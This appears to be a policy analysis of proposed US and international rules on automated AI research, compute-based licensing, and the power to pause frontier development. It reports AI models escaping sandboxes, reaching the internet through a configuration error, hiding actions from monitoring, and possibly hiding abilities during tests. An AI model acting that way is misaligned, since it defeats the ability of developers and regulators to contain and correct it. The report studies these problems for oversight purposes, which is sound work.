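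Perhaps the most difficult objection for people drafting a law is that AI research looks very much like other software work. An engineer might ask Claude to fix a bug in a program that moves data between computers. The fix could speed up the company's billing system, its chatbot and the training of its next model. If the law counted such fixes as AI research, it would interrupt ordinary maintenance, but excluding them might miss thousands of small improvements that together made research much faster.

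Drafters could avoid some of this by regulating actions instead of types of code. Launching a training run on 10,000 chips is a distinct event that leaves records, and a rule could require a person to understand and approve it. But the rule would leave the earlier steps, including choosing and designing experiments, largely automated.

Some people who take the danger seriously also distrust the limits meant to reduce it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the IFP team says it isn't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, partly because governments might implement it badly. Rules could burden the more cautious companies most, or create an agency whose powers end up helping a few favoured firms.

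### Independent reasons and borrowed ones

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked only for the option of slowing down and did not specify a cap. As Fist and colleagues complain, the letter doesn't justify its claims in detail, so readers have to infer the signatories' reasons. Their motive might be selfish, since automated research could take their jobs, but many probably own shares in their employers and would lose money from a slowdown. Their support is better evidence that informed people believe the danger is real than that anyone wants a limit for other reasons.

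Several industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have also suggested that they would support managing the pace. Companies may have a reason unrelated to catastrophic risk, because a common limit would stop rivals from overtaking them. That reason would justify a limit that preserved the present ranking, but it wouldn't give the leading company a reason to want strict supervision of its own research.

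The Center for American Progress has adopted both the safety organisations' goal and their reason for it. It proposes a joint select committee (a temporary committee with members from both houses of Congress) to address the danger of automated AI research.

Khanna is open about where his bill came from. Common Dreams quotes him on extinction, loss of control and misuse. He told CNBC that he wanted to "give voice to the AI safety community", and he drew on conversations with METR, MIRI and Palisade Research, which all study dangerous AI behaviour. His attacks on "tech lords" suggest that he also wants to reduce the power of large technology companies. He could also pursue that aim through competition law or higher taxes, neither of which would limit automated research.

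ARI is a broader organisation that also backed bills on children's chatbots, secret data centre deals and whistleblowers in September and October 2026. One of ARI's reasons for disclosure is that the filings would produce evidence on whether automated research leads to runaway acceleration or stalls, which would interest sceptics, economists and investors. But the filings would be confidential, with public summaries only for safety and oversight, so most people with an everyday interest in the answer would see little beyond the government's periodic aggregate reports.

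The best reason that doesn't depend on catastrophic risk comes from people who want AI to advance. Fist and colleagues argue that AI-driven disruption could provoke a backlash and crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. A business group that dismissed the risk of extinction could support some preparation to avoid that outcome. It would want research guidelines drafted in advance and a better-funded government testing centre, but it would have no reason to want a cap that applied before the public was angry.

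The removal test therefore leaves some disclosure and planning in place. It leaves very little of a cap, and nothing that resembles Khanna's ban.

### Prospects in Congress

As of December 2026 no federal law limited automated AI research. ARI's framework was still an advocacy group's proposal. Khanna announced his bill in September by giving CNBC a summary, and there is no sign that it has advanced since. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed lapses when it ends on 3 January 2027, so Khanna would need to start again in the next one.

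Both houses would have to agree to create the committee proposed by the Center for American Progress. Hindustan Times notes that earlier working groups and committees on AI produced little more than basic proposals and road maps. Congress could give the new committee's proposals a faster route to a vote, as it did in 2011 for a joint select committee on the budget deficit, but that committee failed to agree on a bill.

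In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, so its recommendations are due about 1 February 2027. Clayton's priority is the narrower problem of incident reporting, which he is considering making mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He also said that the government should stay informed without "holding people back from making these developments". Quarterly filings on research automation might fit that approach, but a cap would not.

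## Licences triggered by training compute

Officials have no agreed way to measure how far a company has automated its research, but they can measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Lawmakers have therefore often used it to decide which models a rule covers. A licence triggered by training compute is the strictest rule of this kind, because a regulator could refuse to grant it. No American or European law requires such a licence, although members of Congress have proposed versions of the idea since 2023.

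### Why compute became the trigger

A developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

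Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, which is close to the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in 2024:

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is well above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but about a third of the 10²⁶ that most American measures use. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶.

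The developer chooses both numbers when it plans the training run, so it knows roughly what C will be before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

Large training runs are also expensive and hard to hide. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill from U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues, would have made data centres report to the government if they could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a centre, working at 40 per cent of its maximum, would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. It would hold about 100,000 of the chips that were standard in 2024, and at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour the run would cost about $140 million. Few companies can afford that, so a high threshold exempts almost every university and small business.

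Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and training compute has been a reasonable proxy for that because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. The EU has two compute thresholds. According to CSET (2025), duties on transparency and copyright apply to models trained with more than 10²³ operations, while duties on safety and security apply only to those above 10²⁵.

### Four duties a threshold can trigger

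Political arguments about licensing often run together four quite different duties.

| Duty | What the developer does | What the government can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tells a public body that a model has crossed the line or soon will | Record the model and ask questions | EU AI Act; President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded |
| Published safety plan | Publishes a plan for handling dangers and follows it | Penalise false statements and broken plans | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act |
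| Pre-release review | Gives officials the model or its test results before release | Examine the model and penalise a refusal to take part | Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act (proposed); President Trump's June 2026 order (voluntary) |
| Refusable licence | Waits for permission | Say no | Sanders–Casar bill (proposed) |

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the training-compute threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer must then reduce the model's risks to a level that the developer sets. The Commission can later restrict or recall the model. China does require public chatbots to pass an official review, but a service's influence on public opinion triggers it, regardless of the model's training compute. Much of the review concerns political content.

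The practical difference between a review and a licence is that, if the government does nothing, the developer can go ahead under a review law but has to wait under a licensing law. An understaffed agency would therefore let everyone through under review and hold everyone up under licensing.

Some critics think a review would turn into a licence anyway. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the Risk Evaluation Act, points out that the Act would give the Department of Energy no formal power to regulate. But the post calls the duty to hand over information, with its heavy fines, a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to become an active one. That isn't certain, since Congress would have to pass another law, but the sponsors do seem to want it, because their bill would have the department recommend licensing requirements. The post also notes that the bill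 provides no new money, so the department would be slow to regulate anyone.

### From the 2023 framework to the Sanders–Casar bill

Sam Altman of OpenAI brought licensing into the debate in Congress in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a one-page framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. As a condition of the licence, companies would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents.

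The framework had no compute threshold and covered many harms unrelated to catastrophe, so someone worried about wrongful arrests could have supported it. In 2025, the two senators introduced the Risk Evaluation Act, which added a compute threshold but replaced the licence with compulsory testing.

Romney's bill, which came between the two, had both a threshold and a power to refuse. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or designed for subjects such as biology and hacking. A developer would have tested its model with an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and sent in the results. The head of the office could then start a review, to be finished within 90 days, and prohibit deployment if the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The bill expressly barred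 the office from requiring tests for any other risk, so a model could not have failed for scheming against its developer. Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress and his Senate term ended.

Both Romney's bill and the Risk Evaluation Act define deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. Training compute's main advantage as a trigger is that the figure is available before training, so it is most useful to a regulator that wants to act before or during training. Neither bill would have let officials refuse permission at that stage. A regulator that waits until release can test the finished model directly and has much less need of the compute figure.

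The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, would impose requirements at an earlier stage. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing an advanced system, and get the department's final approval before releasing it to the public. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" abilities, including helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions.

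The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to enforce promises that companies have already made. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

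The bill's public summaries define superintelligence by capability, without a compute threshold, and their definitions differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* requires a system to exceed human performance across "most domains". A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet the first definition, but it would be much harder to prove that any current model meets the second. With prison sentences at stake, a company would want to know before training whether the law would cover its model, and a compute threshold would let it work that out.

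The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that employees at several leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but gives it long odds. Even some safety advocates have held back. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

### The Senate negotiations

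A less drastic proposal came from the Senate's leadership. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters story published on 11 September, reported that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a power to block the release of unsafe models. The story relied on unnamed aides and a lobbyist. Developers could challenge a block in federal court. They would also have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the bill would override some state laws. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the products.

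The Senate bill would let a developer release its model unless the government stepped in, so it would not create a licence. It would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", which could mean a compute threshold or something else. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that nobody had published a text. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

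By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election. In November he instead hoped both parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

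As of early December 2026, no federal licence exists, and the Sanders–Casar bill will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. President Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

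Not every Democrat would vote for a licence. Senator John Hickenlooper, who wants a plan for AI regulation ready on the first day, lists third-party evaluation and clear accountability rules among his priorities. The law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt a risk-management framework. This requirement is much closer to a compulsory safety plan than to a licence.

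### How the trigger loses its accuracy

The main technical objection is that the link between training compute and danger keeps changing. Apollo's primer assumed that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need 10²⁵ in just over two years, so a fixed American threshold would miss a model as capable as one it covers now. Cheaper chips would also bring more companies above the threshold, including some whose models were by then unremarkable.

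Developers can also improve a model without increasing its training compute, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model uses 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for a million tokens first, it uses about 1,000 times as much compute and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute is still 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

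SB 53's threshold includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The formula C = 6ND covers only ordinary training, so the developer has to add the reinforcement learning compute from its own records. A model might cross the threshold months after its first training run ended.

In many recent models, only some of the parameters are used for each token, and the formula's N should count only those. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion at a time would need just 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than half the European threshold. A developer could also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model would gain some of the large one's ability, but only a fraction of the compute would be counted unless the law also included the compute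 used to train the large model.

Researchers disagree about how useful compute thresholds are. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), thought compute was the best first filter available but would not use it alone to decide what a developer has to do. These positions are closer than they sound. A poor filter does limited damage if it only decides which models officials look at, but much more if it decides which models are legal.

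### Proposed repairs

Lawmakers could move the threshold. Romney's bill would have required the commerce secretary to recommend any changes to Congress at least every two years. If efficiency triples each year, it grows ninefold in that time. The Risk Evaluation Act lets the energy secretary propose a new definition at any time, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution. The European Commission can amend its thresholds without new legislation, which is quicker but gives officials more power over who is covered.

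A revenue test, such as SB 53's $500 million threshold, protects small companies and is easy to check, but it would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

Lawmakers want to regulate capability, and the Sanders–Casar bill does so directly. But nobody can establish a model's abilities until it exists, and a model may hide them during tests. A capability threshold can also be very hard to define. Most large models can deceive a person in some circumstances, so a ban on systems able to deceive humans could cover nearly all of them.

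Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating the companies that spend the most on AI research and development rather than individual models. This would deal better with distillation, later training and internal use, since these all happen inside a company that the law already covers. But refusing a licence to a whole company because of a problem with one model would shut down services that millions of people use, so a regulator might never dare to do it.

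It seems best to use a company's spending or planned compute to determine whether it must apply for a licence, and tests of the model to decide whether it can go ahead. Romney's bill worked roughly this way for weapons and hacking. The evidence on tests for scheming is too weak for them to decide licences on loss-of-control grounds, so a regulator that refused a licence for that reason would have to rely heavily on judgement.

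### Incumbents, open models and slow agencies

Critics have suspected since Altman's testimony that large companies want licences to keep out competitors. If a review costs $20 million, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the review, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent. Large companies can also hire the agency's former staff and help write its standards.

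The usual reply is that the threshold protects start-ups, but that protection weakens as computing prices fall. A company that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations has already spent about $140 million on computing, so a $20 million review adds only a seventh. If computing prices halved every two years, the same run would cost $35 million after four years, and the same review would add more than half. Romney's bill stated that new requirements should not bar new entrants, but this statement of Congress's opinion gave newcomers no exemption.

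Executives who ask for regulation may be frightened, self-interested or both, and it is hard to tell which. The Los Angeles Times counts Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk among those calling for more government oversight. Supporting a licence that the government might refuse to their own companies would be a better sign of sincerity.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, raise a harder problem. Both Romney's bill and the Risk Evaluation Act treat publishing the weights as deployment. Since nobody can recall a downloaded model, a cautious regulator might never approve publication, and researchers and small companies would lose models that they can study and adapt cheaply. Supporters of licensing reply that someone should check models before publication because they can't be recalled. That is convincing for an American model with dangerous abilities, but licensing does little about a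 Chinese one. Although Romney's bill covered any model accessible to users in the United States, American officials can't easily stop people from copying a file that a foreign company has put online.

Agencies may also be too slow. Under Romney's bill, a developer that was refused a licence, requested a second review and then appealed to the commerce secretary could have waited nine months, long enough for rivals to release several new models. Opponents of licensing often cite American nuclear power, where slow and expensive approvals helped discourage new reactors while coal plants kept polluting. Drug approvals, by contrast, became much faster after a 1992 law let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers.

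Fees would not remove the delay in setting up a new agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it, and many of its rules took longer. A similar timetable under the Sanders–Casar bill would halt advanced AI development for well over a year, which some of the bill's supporters would welcome. Congress could require licences without a long pause by starting with the government's existing testing centre and letting models go ahead if a review deadline passed without a decision, though this would give less protection.

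### Who else might want a licence

Three groups could want some kind of licence even if they gave no weight to catastrophic risk, but each would want a different one.

Established AI companies would gain most from a threshold low enough to include their smaller rivals, perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP or below, and from conditions they already met. They might also value the legal certainty of a licence, but they would have no commercial reason to want a regulator that could refuse them one.

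Rivals and critics of big technology firms would want licences for dominant companies. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a commission that would license the dominant online platforms and could revoke a licence for repeated, serious misconduct. They based the requirement on a platform's size because they were concerned about competition, privacy and harm to users. An AI version might require a dominant developer to give rivals fair access to its models. Training compute would be a poor trigger for such a licence, since a company can dominate a market with a model that took little compute to train. The licence conditions would also not include tests for loss of control.

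Security agencies come closest to wanting the whole provision, and Romney's bill shows what they might ask for. It would have required the head of the new office to have national security experience, and the office would have worked with the National Security Agency and the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, among others. Besides preventing mass death, an agency would want to stop thefts and ordinary cyberattacks, or to learn what a model can do before an enemy does. For those purposes it might want a much lower threshold for specialised models. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

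The removal test therefore leaves a fairly strong power to review or block models that could help an attacker, but no requirement to get permission before training and no reason to refuse a model only because it might escape human control. The Senate talks could well reach a similar result, since Cruz described their subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Under a law limited to those threats, a developer could release a model that regularly deceived the developer's own staff, as long as the model didn't help anyone build a weapon.

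## The capacity to pause development

Licensing lets a regulator stop a model before a company trains or releases it, but a government may also need to stop work that has already begun. It can build the capacity to do that without deciding to use it. A senator who thinks a pause in 2027 would be a mistake could still vote for the legal power and the inspectors, since an accident might change her mind faster than a new agency could hire staff.

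How hard a pause is depends on what has to stop. Switching off one running system is much like grounding a faulty aircraft. Halting training leaves existing systems running but prevents companies from making stronger ones. If the halt covers several countries, each government also has to believe that the others have stopped.

Any pause takes five steps. Someone has to detect a reason to stop, someone with authority has to decide to stop, and engineers have to stop the work. Someone other than those engineers should then verify that it has stopped, and everyone needs to know what would allow it to restart. As of December 2026, most of these steps exist only inside AI companies.

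| Step | Inside a company | US federal government | Between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Companies monitor their models, with gaps | Voluntary access to new models; some incident reports reach state offices | Intelligence agencies and export-control officers, with no shared system |
| Decision | Executives decide | No law written to let officials halt training | No body has the authority |
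| Execution | Engineers stop training runs and cut off access | Officials would depend on the company | Each government can act only at home |
| Verification | Voluntary reviews by outsiders | None | Methods mostly on paper |
| Resumption | The company sets its own conditions | No rules | No rules |

The European Commission can restrict or recall a model on the EU market, but that power doesn't clearly cover a training run. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Granting that request could give a judge a power that no legislature has created.

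### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited as reasons the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare the latest models for release. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

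The September pause was shorter but covered more. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, then resumed training and internal use.

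Both pauses show that a company can decide to stop and carry out the decision quickly. Detecting the problems went less well. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. It would hardly have needed such a large review if it had noticed those actions promptly.

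Verification was the weakest step. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI also waited until 23 October to announce that training had resumed three weeks earlier. A rival or foreign government that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did would have waited those three weeks for no reason.

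Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, Anthropic itself decided to pause and judged when the work was safe to resume.

### Anthropic's pledge and Amodei's essay

Anthropic had previously promised more than this. Its responsible scaling policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

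If a rival is two weeks behind, a company that pauses for two months loses its lead, and the rival may then train the same dangerous model with less care. But a close race is also when a company is most tempted to neglect safeguards, so the new policy withdraws the promise when outsiders would most want it.

Both companies paused some work that summer, although Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. A company that pauses to repair a sandbox stops for days or weeks and loses little of its lead. The old pledge could have required Anthropic to stop until it had solved a research problem, which might take years. The events of 2026 are good evidence that companies will make short pauses for repairs, but almost no evidence about whether they would make the longer kind.

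On 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower development of AI capabilities. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

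Embedded evaluators would help most with verification. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in September could have seen whether training had stopped and whether the patches worked. Companies would find it harder to coordinate their pace privately, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A joint slowdown would probably need the government's approval, and President Trump's reply was discouraging. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that legislation on AI couldn't be rushed.

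### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two bills in the House of Representatives would give federal officials some of the powers that only companies have now.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| What can stop | Running systems and access to them | Development, deployment and internal use |
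| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, with criminal penalties for wilful violations |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would cover any system developed with more than $100 million of computing at market prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down.

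The department would also have to consider milder measures. A company might slow a system, disable one of its abilities, or move whatever depended on it to a backup or an earlier version. If a hospital network relied on the faulty model, for example, an abrupt shutdown could do more harm than the fault.

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. It also includes a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding an action from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if no one is hurt. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would then have to check compliance by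 audit, inspection or other means. This would improve on the pauses at OpenAI, which no law required any outsider to check.

The bill has no rule for when development may resume. An order would have no expiry date, and the secretary would not have to state what the company must do to end it. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail automatically if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

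None of the listed actions would stop training. Under the bill, an order "may include" them, so a secretary might try to add others, but a court would probably be wary of finding a power as large as stopping training in a law about ensuring that systems can be switched off.

The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", while the attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The government's lawyers could reasonably answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the lawyers would still have to explain how an unreleased model counted as a system that OpenAI offered to others and that had earned $500 million. The department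 could update the definitions by rule, and it would need to if Congress wanted the law to cover internal models.

A shutdown order also works only on copies that the company controls, so any published, stolen or escaped copies would keep running.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, comes much closer to granting a power to pause development. It mostly concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

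The warning might come from an independent verification organisation, which is a licensed outside body. Each developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would have to retain one. The verifier could see the company's unredacted records at any time, and if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary.

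The secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. At a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the company met them or the risk passed. This is the most complete rule for resumption in either bill.

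The trigger is the main weakness. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and sets the same thresholds of casualties and damage as the state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. A developer would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to tell the government when its research model reached the internet in September. It is much less likely that the secretary could have shown an impending disaster on that scale and ordered the pause that the company chose for itself.

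The idea of imminence is also hard to apply to loss of control. Officials can see a hurricane coming, but a model that is learning to deceive its developers may give no such sign, and by the time the danger is obvious, an order to pause development may be useless. A lower standard would let officials act earlier but would also lead to more mistaken orders.

Lawyers could also argue about when the power begins to apply to training. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company partway through a run might claim that it has no frontier model to suspend yet. The word "development" suggests that Congress would want the power to apply before that point. The power clearly covers further training of a model already above the threshold.

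Neither bill had left committee by the latest reports, and this Congress has until 3 January to pass them. Lieu wants his bill passed in the session after the election. He will have more influence in January, when he becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues. The new version would add disclosure and audits for AI that improves itself, and would override only the weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast had found no text of the new version as of 26 November, so the suspension power could still change. The Sanders–Casar bill would go further than either bill by pausing training above 10²⁵ operations without waiting for an emergency.

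### An agreement that covers every country

US officials could suspend every American training run, but they would still have no control over Chinese ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

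The four MIRI researchers propose a coalition led by the two countries. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. The ban would start well below the frontier, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

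To enforce these limits, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence and police agencies would trace sales through the supply chain, require owners to report their chips, look for unusual electricity use, listen to whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites at short notice. New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Anyone with more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

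An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A small hidden cluster of 16, working at 40 per cent of their maximum, could break the monitoring rule by reaching 10²² operations in 18 days, but it would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ and break the ban. Breaking the ban quickly would take thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide.

Inspectors in the monitored facilities would check whether chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. They would need physical access at first. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of the checking and make inspections less frequent, but these mechanisms still need development.

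Better algorithms would weaken this limit, as they would any fixed compute threshold, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring. Enforcing this ban would be far more intrusive than counting chips, because people can develop useful ideas with little or no computing hardware.

The halt could last for decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely. The proposal acknowledges that the world would lose some beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the controls might help authoritarian governments. It also acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

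Chips are hard to track even in friendly countries. Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that American agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling, and the Commerce Department put it on its trade blacklist only in November 2026. An agreement between governments would bring cooperation from both ends of the supply chain, but a government that wanted to cheat could obstruct inspectors much more effectively than a company can.

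### AI 2040: Plan A

AI 2040: Plan A is a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. It recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A manages the delay differently from the MIRI draft. It lets the world's computing power keep growing, so AI still improves, but tries to suppress better algorithms. It also relies heavily on openness, with research ideas "required to be totally transparent to the public". If companies have to publish what they discover, foreign governments and outside scientists can see whether anyone is moving too fast. The MIRI draft relies more on inspectors and a registry of chips. Publication can't reveal a secret data centre, so an agreement like Plan A would also need a way to find the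 chips.

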